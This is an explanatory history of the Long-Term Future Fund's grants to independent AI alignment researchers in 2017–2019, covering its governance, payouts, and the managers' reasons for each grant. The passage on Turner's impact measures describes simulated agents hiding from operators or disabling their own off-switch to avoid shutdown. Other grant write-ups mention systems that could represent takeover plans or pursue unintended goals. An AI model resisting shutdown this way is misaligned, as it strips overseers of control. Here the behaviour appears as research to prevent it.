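# Long-Term Future Fund grants to independent alignment researchers, 2017 to 2019

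## The Long-Term Future Fund and why it turned to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations from supporters of effective altruism and grants them to work meant to protect humanity's long-run future, above all from the risks of advanced AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use argument and evidence to try to work out where money or effort does the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes the movement, launched the fund in February 2017 as one of four under the name EA Funds. For a year and a half, the fund made grants only to organisations. In late 2018 a new committee began making grants to individuals as well, including some who had no institution. These grants were roughly $10,000 to $70,000 each and paid for people to study or research AI alignment. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund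 with a new team.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Some of it is experimental, and some is conceptual, such as trying to state exactly what it would mean for a machine to accept correction. Conceptual work requires little beyond time, a computer and colleagues who will find the mistakes, so independent researchers can do it without an employer, university post or laboratory paying for it. The main thing these researchers lack is money to live on.

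The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did theoretical alignment research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught workshops on how to reason better. Both received large grants from the fund and had close ties to the community around the discussion site LessWrong.

### What CEA promised donors

A donor-pooled fund combines gifts from many people and lets someone with more time and knowledge decide where the money goes. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made the case for one in *Introducing the EA Funds*, posted on 8 February 2017. A careful donor has to work out which cause matters most, which approaches to it succeed, and which charity taking such an approach still needs money, and that is a lot of work for every donor to repeat. Two earlier schemes, which EA Funds credits as its inspiration, had already let donors hand this work over. The EA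 Giving Group pooled donations and sent them where Nick Beckstead advised. A lottery run by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano let one randomly chosen donor allocate everybody's contribution.

EA Funds opened on 28 February 2017 with funds for global health, animal welfare, the long-run future and the effective altruism community. Beckstead managed the last two. All the managers worked for GiveWell, which recommends charities, or for the Open Philanthropy Project, a much larger grantmaker that directed most of the movement's money. CEA chose them because it trusted their judgement and because they knew what Open Philanthropy was about to fund, and so where gaps would remain.

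The launch post, Vaughan's *EA Funds beta launch* (2017), compared the funds to mutual funds and gave donors several reasons to think their money would do more there than elsewhere. One reason, important for what followed, was that a manager with a separate pot could pay for projects that were unusual, risky, urgent or too small to be worth raising with Open Philanthropy's leadership. CEA also pitched the funds to the wider public. Product Hunt's *Effective Altruism Funds* (2017), a 13 March listing on a site for new products, described them as an "evidence-based charity portfolio", and CEA's founders told readers there that expert managers were "putting in hundreds of hours of research" to compare giving opportunities. Giving What We Can's *Introducing Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) recommended the funds to members of that organisation, which CEA also ran.

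Before the launch, a commenter who writes as Larks, and whom Vaughan quoted, asked when the money would end up anywhere different if the same people also handed out Open Philanthropy's. Vaughan's answer relied on what effective altruists call "funging", from fungible. Suppose the fund pays a charity $10,000 that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have paid. Open Philanthropy then spends its $10,000 on the next best thing on its list, so the donor has in effect bought Open Philanthropy's last and least valuable grant. Vaughan thought this would still be a very good purchase, possibly better than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, and presented it as the worst a donor could expect.

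A donor gave to CEA, chose how to split the gift among the four funds and got one tax receipt. CEA then owned the money. A fund's manager could only recommend grants, which CEA's trustees had to approve before CEA paid the grantee. Vaughan told donors that this meant trusting CEA, and disclosed that Beckstead was one of its trustees.

This arrangement later complicated grants to individuals in particular. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records two grants that the managers recommended and CEA did not approve, one of them because the request did not meet the legal requirements for paying an individual. As the fund was closing, a manager wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that one reason for leaving was that many of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, had been legally complex and had created risk for CEA.

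### Two payouts in seventeen months

The fund made its first grant three weeks after the launch. According to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), Andrew Critch had asked for $50,000 to start the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that would give administrative and technical help to people researching threats to humanity's survival. On 21 March 2017 Beckstead gave it $14,838, all the fund held, and covered the rest from other pools of money he advised on. He thought the idea made sense, he knew Critch and believed Critch could carry it out, and he could check in a year or two whether it had helped. He had done little to check whether anyone else would have funded it. The launch post had described this kind of grant, a small sum for a new project run by someone the manager trusted.

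Then the payments stopped, but donations kept arriving. CEA's first progress report, *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, put donations to all four funds at $672,925, including $118,342 for the long-term future. Recurring donations were bringing in another $8,151 a month. CEA had called the launch a three-month trial, and based on these results, it announced in the report that the project would continue in some form.

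Henry Stanley, a donor who liked the idea of the funds and had urged others to use them, began asking in January 2018 why so much of the money was unspent. That spring he published figures showing that the four funds together held $1.1 million in cash. The Long-Term Future Fund held $348,167, or 95% of everything it had ever received, while the animal welfare fund held 18%. Effective altruist organisations had said in a survey that a donation a year later was worth 12% less to them than one today. At that rate, a year's delay on the Long-Term Future Fund's balance alone would cost about $42,000, though Stanley wondered whether the 12% was right, given how much money Open Philanthropy had to offer. The cash also earned no interest. The funds had no payment schedule, so donors could not tell whether it would be better to give directly to a charity. Stanley wanted the funds to make payments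 every three months or so, keep idle money in government bonds, and be honest about how much time their managers had.

Some of the replies went further than Stanley did. One commenter argued that the whole system of funders had a gap. Open Philanthropy had too few staff to look at a $10,000 project, the funds had the same problem, and EA Grants, a CEA programme meant for small projects, kept postponing its opening by a month every month. Funding something at that stage means betting on a person, so the funder must either already know the person or put a lot of effort into assessing them. Another commenter, who had received an EA Grant, said a good grantmaker would instead talk to people about their projects for five hours, decide how far to trust them, and hand out money accordingly.

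In an April 2018 update, Beckstead told donors that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals to the fund for small new projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, because his other duties left him no time to vet them. This excluded anyone applying for support to spend a year on independent alignment research. He was less concerned about waste than about the possibility that a badly chosen project might represent an important idea poorly, or might fail but linger and keep a better one from taking its place. He referred small applicants to EA Grants and expected to pay out about once a year, mostly to organisations that he knew and had supported before.

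### Gaensbauer's complaint and Beckstead's reply

By July the cash had grown to about $1 million, partly because cryptocurrency holders had donated some of their gains. CEA had promised in April to explain its plans within a couple of weeks but had not done so. On 23 July 2018 Evan Gaensbauer, who followed the funds closely but did not give to them, published a long complaint about both of Beckstead's funds on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that Beckstead was not running the funds the way donors had understood he would when they gave. The fund's page advised people who preferred established organisations not to donate, because Beckstead had a record of backing newer ones and would probably continue. His April update said nearly the reverse, and EA Grants, where he was sending everyone else, was closed to applications.

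Gaensbauer also did not accept that a demanding job elsewhere explained the silence. The managers of the health and animal funds had comparable jobs, yet that spring they had paid out $1.5 million from the health fund and $750,000 from the animal fund, and had answered donors' questions in public. He asked CEA to appoint more managers and suggested that people stop giving to the other two funds until something changed.

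Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up all the money. He said he had made so few before because most of the grants he wanted to make could go through Open Philanthropy, and he had focused on that work because the sums were larger. When pressed on what donors had been led to expect, he said it had been unclear when the funds began how much would go to new organisations. Since then, EA Grants had started, he had met fewer new organisations worth backing than he expected, and Open Philanthropy's support for established ones had grown faster than he expected. He regretted that the page said "likely" when "may" would have been more accurate, but he thought the natural reading was that donors were giving him money to regrant at his discretion.

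Beckstead was partly right about the wording. The fund's main description mentioned only organisations working on the long-term future, without specifying whether they should be new or established. But the launch post had explicitly offered donors risky and very small projects, so Gaensbauer's reading was reasonable. Gaensbauer accepted that Beckstead had acted in good faith and blamed CEA for never correcting the impression.

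Beckstead's explanation did more damage to the fund than the complaint had. A separate fund is useful to donors when it pays for things the larger one will not. If one person manages both, each good idea goes to whichever is larger and easier to use, and the smaller fund gets what remains. Here little remained, so the money went unspent. Beckstead's lack of time made this worse, but a manager with unlimited time would have had the same reason to send his best ideas to Open Philanthropy. Donors had been attracted by the chance of beating the minimum Vaughan described in 2017, but they were getting roughly that minimum after a delay, which answered the question Larks had asked before the launch.

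CEA paid the grants on 15 August 2018. According to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), the Long-Term Future Fund gave $488,994 to MIRI, $174,021 to CFAR, $162,537 to CEA itself for a project to expand academic research on global priorities, and $91,450 to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. These grants came to about $917,000, some 98% of what the fund paid out under Beckstead. The amounts followed each organisation's staff numbers, with some tilt towards MIRI. Beckstead referred readers to what Open Philanthropy had already published about the organisations for his opinion of them.

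He also suggested that they use the money to save their employees' time, for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He suggested this because their work was "otherwise much less funding constrained than it used to be". He left out university groups because he thought their rules would prevent such spending, and the head of operations at an Oxford institute confirmed that Oxford's would.

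Gaensbauer reasonably defended spending on staff. People at these charities had often given up better pay elsewhere. Still, this was odd to read for someone who had given to the fund believing that good work was going unfunded. One anonymous reader asked whether the reasons, a paragraph and four bullet points for over $1 million across the two funds, were a joke or an insult. Others observed that any donor in the movement would have named these charities without help. One donor, who had once worked for CEA, wrote that they were grateful to be able to leave the choice to someone as well informed as Beckstead, though they could presumably have got much the same result by copying Open Philanthropy's list.

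### The new committee

According to its *EA Funds* update of August 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began looking for Beckstead's successors in late May, after Stanley's posts and two months before Gaensbauer's. Beckstead had agreed to step down once he had made a last set of grants. In the update, he said he thought the two funds needed managers who had no other way of making most of their grants, and so had better reason than he did to give the funds real attention. He was right, because a manager with no other source of grant money has to find grants that suit the fund.

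The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) named the new teams in the last week of October. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* listed five unpaid managers for the Long-Term Future Fund: Matt Fallshaw as chair, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, joined by Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation. CEA expected a team to put more total effort into finding and vetting grants than a single manager could, to have time to publish fuller reasons, and to know more people. It also scheduled payouts for November, February and June, which was most of what Stanley had asked for. When a reader commented that the community had foreseen these problems long ago, CEA agreed that donors' feedback had largely inspired the changes. CEA called the changes a pilot and kept the health fund under its single manager as a sort of control group.

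As far as the public record shows, there was no open competition for the seats. Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who had helped build the original LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum websites, said he had consulted Marek Duda, who ran EA Funds at CEA, and picked the team members for their intelligence, knowledge, and connections to advisers and likely grantees. Fallshaw had sat on MIRI's board from 2014 until shortly before the appointment and still spent close to half his time on MIRI projects. The fund had therefore moved away from Open Philanthropy and somewhat closer to MIRI, the largest recipient of its money. Fallshaw left the committee in mid-2019, when, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), Wage took over as chair.

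Larks, who by then published a long review of AI safety organisations every December to help donors choose among them, welcomed the promise of regular grants in his 2018 review but doubted that it would solve the underlying problem. The year before, he had called Beckstead probably the most important funder in the whole field. He reasoned that someone in that position must have come across plenty of possible grants in the course of his work, and would have made them if the fund had really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy. Larks thought more managers might find more ideas that nobody objected to, but expected little else to change.

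By his own account, Beckstead mostly did not look for small projects, though the argument assumes that he saw them and turned them down. The committee did look. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) reports that in a hurried first round of applications, the committee saw many that it thought promising, ran out of time to assess them, and paid out $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 available. The shortage of good small projects that Beckstead reported was therefore at least partly a shortage of time to assess them, which five people could help to relieve. Larks also worried about willingness to take risks, which more time would not change. Beckstead had feared that an unvetted project might harm the field if it went wrong, and the new managers would have to be willing to take that risk with other people's money.

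## What the fund paid for in its four rounds of 2018 and 2019

Between November 2018 and November 2019 the new committee ran four rounds, and the fund paid out $1,852,347 in 54 grants. Thirteen of these, worth $326,000 or a little under 18% of the money, went to individuals for technical alignment research or for study leading up to it. The rest paid for forecasting websites, research camps, a community café in Moscow, a novel, therapy, biosecurity and a few organisations. Many of those grants also went to individuals, which can easily make the fund's spending on independent alignment research look much larger than it was.

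### The four rounds

The November 2018 round was small. EA Funds lists $40,000 for MIRI, $10,000 for Ought (a non-profit trying to put alignment ideas to practical use), $21,000 for an AI safety summer school, $20,000 for an online forecasting community and about $4,500 for an informal AI safety meeting alongside a machine learning conference. Nobody got money for their own alignment research. More than 50 smaller projects had applied, and the managers, who had about $120,000, would have liked to give them about $250,000 in all. From this they guessed that smaller projects could use about $800,000 a year. They thought 40% of the money should go to such projects and 60% to established organisations, which implied a fund paying out $2 million a year.

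Then the fund unexpectedly received about $715,000 from a donor whom EA Funds does not name. The gift arrived after applications for the next round had been open for a month, so the managers reopened them for another two weeks. They recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. CEA paid for 21 of them, worth $875,150, and private donors paid for the other two. The payment date was 21 March 2019, but the round is named for April, when the managers published their reasons. It was the largest of the four rounds, and if the managers spent the whole gift, one donor funded most of it and everyone else's donations covered only about $208,000.

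The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grants totaling $415,697. Habryka thought them roughly 25% less cost-effective than April's. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave the total as $439,197, although the grants in that post add up to only $409,197. The two lists differ by $6,500 because the forum post has $13,500 for Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who was planning a novel, and the fund's own site has $20,000. Nobody seems to have explained why the forum post's total is $30,000 too high for its own list. The managers had also recommended an unnamed applicant who then took money from another source, so perhaps whoever calculated the total included that grant.

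For the last round, paid on 22 November 2019, Habryka (2019) lists 15 grants that add up to $466,000, but the printed total is $471,000. The larger figure comes from an earlier version of the list. Habryka's forum copy of the same write-ups, *Long-Term Future Fund*, listed the Topos Institute at $52,000 and Dixon-Luinenburg at $23,000, while the fund's site now lists them at $50,000 and $20,000.

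### Sorting the grants

The tables below sort the grants by what the money paid for. A grant counts under organisations only if an organisation received it in its own name for general running costs. Events, courses, coaching, books and videos count as community work, even when they teach alignment, unless they concern a risk other than AI, such as pandemics. The tables divide AI research and study into technical work and work on strategy and policy, which includes forecasting projects. Everything else goes under other risks, including a few projects that address no particular risk.

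Amounts in this table are in thousands of dollars, rounded.

| Class | November 2018 | April 2019 | August 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research or training by individuals | none | Turner 30, Kunapuli 30, Srinivasan 30, Girardo 30, Lummis 10 | Gietelink Oldenziel 30, Lynn 23, Siegenfeld 20, Skalse 10 | Kovařík 43, Wentworth 30, Demski 30, Collman 10 |
| AI strategy and forecasting | Gooen 20 | Aguirre 70, Gooen 70, Avin 40, McCaslin 30, Jacob L. 27 | Whittlestone 75.1, Mindermann 37, Manheim 30 | McCaslin 40 |
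| Community work | Kulveit 21, Lummis and DiMarco 4.5 | Matyuhin 50, Miles 39, Tyre 30, AI Safety Camp 25, Flexman 20, Lintz 17.9 | Hilton (civil service careers) 60, AI Safety Camp 41, Bye 23, Dixon-Luinenburg 20 | Topos Institute 50, Pourtahmaseb-Sasi 40, AI Safety Camp 29, Dixon-Luinenburg 20, Van Nostrand 19 |
| Organisations | MIRI 40, Ought 10 | CFAR 150, MIRI 50, Ought 50 | Roam Research 10 | Roam Research 20 |
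| Other risks | none | Caviola 50, Alexanian 26.3 | Chambers 36.6 | Hilton (parliamentary group) 62, Fish 30, Crawford 25, Pannu 18 |

| Class | Grants | November 2018 | April 2019 | August 2019 | November 2019 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment, individuals | 13 | $0 | $130,000 | $83,000 | $113,000 | $326,000 | 17.6% |
| AI strategy and forecasting | 10 | $20,000 | $237,000 | $142,062 | $40,000 | $439,062 | 23.7% |
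| Community work | 17 | $25,500 | $181,900 | $144,000 | $158,000 | $509,400 | 27.5% |
| Organisations | 7 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $330,000 | 17.8% |
| Other risks | 7 | $0 | $76,250 | $36,635 | $135,000 | $247,885 | 13.4% |
| All | 54 | $95,500 | $875,150 | $415,697 | $466,000 | $1,852,347 | 100% |

Some of these placements are debatable. Connor Flexman and Elizabeth Van Nostrand were doing independent research, but it was on how people pick up expertise, so they are listed under community work. Lucius Caviola's postdoctoral research on the psychology of effective altruism and long-termism doesn't fit well in any category. Sam Hilton's August grant paid for someone to help British civil servants with their careers, which could also count as policy work. David Manheim's project on how states and companies behave drew on his earlier work on biological weapons, though he proposed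 to apply it to AI.

Two of the doubtful cases affect the alignment total. The Topos Institute's founders apply category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, to alignment among other things, but the grant paid for a summit. Robert Miles makes videos about alignment and told the fund that he hoped to become a technical researcher himself. Counting both as alignment research would raise its share of the money from 18% to 22%. Adding every camp, school and meeting on AI safety would bring it to 29%, and the loosest count, which also includes MIRI and Ought, would bring it to 37%.

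In April the five people in the alignment class received $130,000, about 15% of what the fund paid. MIRI, CFAR and Ought received $250,000, about 29%. CFAR's $150,000 was more than the five people's total, as was the $167,000 for three forecasting projects. The alignment share rose to 20% in August and 24% in November, mainly because the large grants to organisations stopped, although the dollar amounts were lower than in April. Excluding organisations, the alignment share showed little trend, at 21% in April, 20% in August and 25% in November.

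The change in what organisations received was much bigger, and it went against the managers' forecast. In late 2018 they had expected to give 40% of the money to small projects and 60% to established organisations. In 2019 MIRI, CFAR and Ought received $250,000 of about $1.76 million, or 14%. The managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR in August, but CFAR found the money elsewhere. Even with that grant, established organisations would have received about a fifth. Small projects received about $1.5 million, nearly twice what the managers had thought such projects could use.

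Habryka told a reader of the November 2019 write-ups that small projects were the most underfunded because Open Philanthropy and other large funders concentrated on bigger organisations. He wanted the fund to support projects until they had a long enough record for those funders to assess. The reader, who knew roughly seven effective altruist organisations well, replied that around half of them were also frustrated with their funding, including some with dozens of staff.

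### The thirteen alignment grantees

Eight of the thirteen received money mainly for research, totaling $230,000. Alex Turner was working on impact measures, which are mathematical rules meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. For example, a machine told to make paperclips should make a few thousand and stop.

Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo were doing deconfusion research, which tries to make vague concepts precise enough to reason about. Kunapuli was studying why most biological mutations kill neither the organism nor its ecosystem, which he hoped would help with AI systems that have to try new things without doing damage. Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can represent board patterns and sequences of moves, but these alone are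 not enough to plan a takeover. Girardo was looking for the basic elements from which a mind builds abstractions on other abstractions.

The later research grants were just as theoretical. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel studied self-reference, and Alexander Siegenfeld wanted better mathematics for describing one complex system at several scales. John Wentworth was building a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Daniel Demski planned to begin by finishing a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory.

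The other five grants, worth $96,000 in total, paid largely for learning. Orpheus Lummis planned to work through textbooks and program well-known learning algorithms from scratch before starting a PhD. Stag Lynn would spend a year on programming, neuroscience and game theory instead of finishing his undergraduate degree. Joar Skalse wanted computing power and a way to stay in Oxford during vacations to improve his machine learning skills. Vojtěch Kovařík, who had done research in mathematics and game theory, would visit AI safety groups for a year. Joe Collman would learn machine learning while looking into debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

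Three of the thirteen had a place at a university. Turner was a third-year PhD student who taught to support himself, Siegenfeld was a fifth-year physics student at MIT, and Skalse was an undergraduate. The managers mentioned no current university place for the other ten, who received $266,000, or 14% of everything the fund paid out. Some of them had recent ties to institutions, though. Kovařík had just finished an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship. The fund's support for university researchers went mostly to people outside this class: Caviola at Harvard, Jess Whittlestone at a research centre in Cambridge, and Chris Chambers, a Cardiff professor campaigning for journals to accept papers before the results are known.

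### What a grant bought

Seven of the thirteen grants were for exactly $30,000. The managers gave a definite length for only three of the thirteen. Turner, for example, had asked for one or more terms away from teaching. Gietelink Oldenziel's $30,000 would cover about a year and a half, Lynn's $23,000 a year and Kovařík's $43,000 a year. Those three grants work out at between about $1,700 and $3,600 a month, which is closer to a student's stipend than to the $75,080 Whittlestone received for one year's salary as a postdoctoral researcher.

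Habryka wrote in EA Funds' account of the April round that grantees only had to spend the money "in some fashion" on the project they had applied for, and follow any legal restrictions CEA set. His own comments about how he hoped they would spend it were not binding.

The managers arranged outside assessment for five of the thirteen, who received $140,000. MIRI's researchers would judge the work of Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, they would also evaluate a paper that Siegenfeld planned to publish, and Gietelink Oldenziel would report to them regularly and get feedback. But the managers did not promise to show donors the assessments, and MIRI was also receiving money from the fund. For the other eight, the published reasons mention no required report, although Collman would have guidance from David Krueger, an alignment researcher.

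Habryka said the managers had too little time to follow up on grants properly, and that he expected to look at results when people applied again. None of the thirteen received a second grant for research or study in these four rounds, so by the end of 2019 this check had hardly applied to them. It was applied unevenly to other grantees. Dixon-Luinenburg and Tegan McCaslin, who was researching AI forecasting and strategy, both got second grants in November 2019, and Habryka reported that they had first sent in drafts, which looked promising. AI Safety Camp got less scrutiny. In April, Habryka wanted to talk at length with its organisers before renewing their grant. When they applied again the next round, he ran out of time for the conversation, but the fund still gave them $41,000. He contacted more past participants before the third grant, and their reports were mostly good.

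### Would anyone else have paid?

Gaensbauer, who had complained strongly about Beckstead's two funds in 2018, reviewed the April list and was pleased. He estimated that both individual donors and larger funders such as Open Philanthropy would have missed 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150 or about 73% of the money. The three he left out were MIRI, CFAR and Ought, so he was assuming that nobody else would have found and paid for any of the small projects. He also gave a more cautious figure of 16 grants and 58% of the money, but he reached it by removing four grants that readers had criticised, and whether a grant is a good idea has little to do with whether someone else would have made it.

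The managers' notes show that other funders had found several of the 20. CEA's EA Grants programme had considered paying for AI Safety Camp, but the two sets of grantmakers agreed that the fund should do it. Jacob L. had already received money from EA Grants and BERI for his forecasting project, and came to the fund because of logistical trouble with other grantmakers. The EA Meta Fund, also part of EA Funds, was sharing the cost of Caviola's research. Private donors paid for the two grants that CEA did not. Without these five, 15 of the 23 grants remain, worth $523,150, or about 57% of the recommended money.

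That figure could be too high or too low. The Meta Fund might not have covered all of Caviola's costs, and one of the private donors knew that the project had applied to the fund, so the fund may have helped it find that donor. On the other hand, some of the remaining 15 may have had backers whom the managers did not mention. The Moscow café partly supports Gaensbauer's assumption, because the Meta Fund had considered it and declined.

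His assumption is more plausible for the alignment grants. The managers named no other funder for any of the five made in April. A reader of the August post complained that, apart from Turner and Manheim, the people who had received grants for independent AI safety research had little or no presence online. If so, another funder would have had trouble learning that they existed. Money for work like theirs also seems to have been generally short. Jan Kulveit, whose summer school had just received a grant, commented on EA Funds' announcement of the November 2018 round that small, new projects on the long-term future could use over $1 million more than they were getting. Kulveit had an obvious interest in saying so, but Habryka basically agreed.

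Even a grant that no other funder would have made can pay for work that would have happened anyway. Turner already had a paid place on a PhD programme, and he had come up with his main idea the summer before he applied. His grant mostly paid for time away from teaching. Someone like Kunapuli, with no university place on record, might not have been able to do the research full-time without a grant.

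## The case for backing people on the fund managers' own judgement

For nine of the thirteen alignment grants, the managers did not cite any alignment research by the grantee that a donor could look up in their published reasons. They relied instead on their own conversations with the applicant, what other researchers told them, and the applicant's plans. The other four grants went to Turner, Skalse, Wentworth and Demski, who received $100,000 of the $326,000.

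The fund managers thought that backing people on their own judgement was a sensible way to pay for early work by little-known researchers. Two of the managers, Oliver Habryka and Alex Zhu, wrote up the reasons for all thirteen grants. They never set out the general case in one place, and some of their reasons are much better than others.

### Backing how someone works

Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, although he wrote in EA Funds' account of the April 2019 round that Turner's work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on what he saw as the core problems of alignment. He liked how Turner had gone about learning and research. Turner had read a large number of mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and asked readers early on what else he should study. He started on real problems before he had covered all the recommended mathematics, wrote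 up his ideas clearly and asked for criticism. He had quickly come up with new ideas about impact measures, and had recently worked on them with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Turner's method is called attainable utility preservation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn the most reward, a number that its designers define. Designers can easily define this number badly, and by the time they notice, the system may have done something they cannot undo. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed giving the system extra goals and reducing its reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The extra goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so a system that keeps its options open for many arbitrary goals will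 probably also keep them open for the goal its designers should have given it.

The penalty for taking action a in situation s, and the reward that remains after it, are:

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / [Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)]

R is the designers' reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Q₁(s, a) is the future reward the system could collect on the first extra goal if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. λ sets how cautious the system is.

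Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing a room by smashing through a vase, or 0.9 for walking around it, which takes longer. It also has two extra goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Smashing the vase cuts one of them to 2, so the penalty is 8. With λ at 0.67, the adjusted reward is 1 − 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.73. Walking around changes the two values by only 0.3 in total, so its adjusted reward is about 0.89. The robot therefore walks around the vase without having been told that vases matter.

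The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, a robot about to be switched off could hide from its operators without being penalized, since it can do more while running than after a shutdown.

Turner and his co-authors tested the method in small grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves square by square and might push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The version that learned by trial and error failed one test, in which it could disable its own off-switch. The formula compares each action with doing nothing for one step. After one idle step the robot still had time to disable the switch, so the formula treated disabling it immediately as almost harmless. Turner and his co-authors suggested comparing outcomes several steps ahead instead. They also found that with λ above 1,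 the robot was so cautious that it never finished its task.

Habryka did not explain his technical doubts in the write-up, so Turner spent five minutes listing every reason he could think of for such pessimism, then asked for more on LessWrong. He wrote that if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first developer to make a system too aggressive, or to drop the penalty, would cause a catastrophe. Other researchers replied that a penalty does not help designers specify the main goal. They also pointed out that almost any action has countless small consequences, including which people meet and have children, and it is hard to say which of these a penalty should count.

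These are serious objections to the method but weaker ones to the grant, because funding the start of a research career also pays for what the person does after the first idea. Turner had told the fund that he wanted to understand several alignment problems deeply, and asking critics for their best arguments was the habit Habryka had praised. Habryka also hoped that others would follow Turner's example, and a grant could encourage them even if work on impact measures produced nothing useful.

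Turner's habits were not enough for Habryka, though. He thought he would not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended a smaller one, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about impact measures. He said he spent too little time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view of the subject. But he had also talked to researchers who shared his doubts, and he did not say why he sided with the enthusiasts. A good reason would be that $30,000 is a cheap way to learn more about an idea that informed people disagree about. But Habryka thought the work could also do harm by drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing what he considered dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

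Turner included the 2019 paper in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the method and adds a way to adjust λ automatically to control how often bad outcomes occur. Neither settles whether impact measures help with the problems Habryka considered central.

Habryka reasoned in much the same way about David Manheim's project on AI strategy. In the Long-Term Future Fund's account of the August 2019 round, he wrote that the project did not excite him and that he was sceptical of much academic work on international relations, its subject. But he trusted Manheim's sense of what was worth working on, largely because Manheim put his thinking online, where others could engage with it. Without that record, he said, he would probably not have recommended the grant, and he would hesitate to recommend another if Manheim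 stopped. This is a better reason than a general liking for how someone thinks, because a donor can read what Manheim has written and check whether he still posts his thinking online.

### Trusting a thinker

Zhu's write-ups for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who received $30,000 each in April 2019, were much shorter than Habryka's for Turner.

Kunapuli's study of mutations was meant to help with two standard problems. One is safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trying new things without trying something disastrous. The other is how a system can keep behaving well in circumstances unlike those it was trained in. A useful mutation changes conditions for every other species nearby, and the ecosystem then either settles into a new pattern or collapses. Collapse is rare, even though an ecosystem may contain billions of organisms, each with tens of thousands of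 interacting genes. An obvious worry about the comparison with AI is that today's ecosystems are the ones that survived. Evolution produced them through an enormous number of deaths and extinctions, which is not how anyone would want an AI system to explore.

Srinivasan's proofs would use a system's design and training to establish what it can represent. Engineers now mostly have to judge this by intuition, which is likely to fail with powerful systems because they find solutions nobody expected, and because competition gives developers a motive to convince themselves that their own system is safe. If AI improves very quickly, a single mistake could be fatal. AlphaGo deals only with a Go board, so it is easy to believe that it cannot plan a takeover, but it would be far harder to show that a system trained on large amounts of human writing cannot represent a plan to seize power.

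Girardo's project on abstraction is the hardest to assess. It drew on several branches of advanced mathematics and on theoretical neuroscience. Zhu described it in one sentence and gave no example of a result that would count as success.

He gave nearly the same reasons for funding all three. He thought their research directions were promising, or "very promising" in Girardo's case, and wrote of each, "I personally learn a lot about AI safety every time I talk with him."

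Before a theory has produced any results, questioning its author may be the best available test. Someone who knows the subject can ask about a case the author has not prepared for and judge whether the answer is specific or just more jargon. Zhu also had practical evidence about Srinivasan, who had managed a six-person engineering team for two years at a company they founded together.

People can still learn a lot from talking to somebody whose main idea is wrong, but Zhu did not name a single thing he had learned. One example for each grant would have given readers something to think about. Girardo at least had a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher. Kunapuli and Srinivasan were the only two of the thirteen for whom Zhu cited neither public alignment work nor anybody else's opinion. MIRI's researchers were going to judge the work of all three, but only after the fund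 had paid.

Habryka said much more about the same kind of research in his August write-up for Joar Skalse. Skalse had co-written a paper on mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, possibly not the one used in training. Habryka thought it was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous twelve months, after the essay series *Embedded Agency*. The paper had helped him work out where the search for good moves takes place in AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, and he had kept using its terms for months. He admitted he did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed. A reader who disagreed with his assessment of the paper could read it and explain why.

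### Paying for time

Some grants mainly gave people money to live on while they found or prepared for the right work. In April 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the forecasting group AI Impacts and was looking for research work. Her subject was AI strategy, so she is not one of the thirteen, but his reasons apply to many of them. McCaslin had spent several years in the community of people working on threats to humanity's survival. A newcomer with the same skills would need years to understand that community and earn its trust, so Habryka thought it would take less to help her find a new place in it than to find and train someone else.

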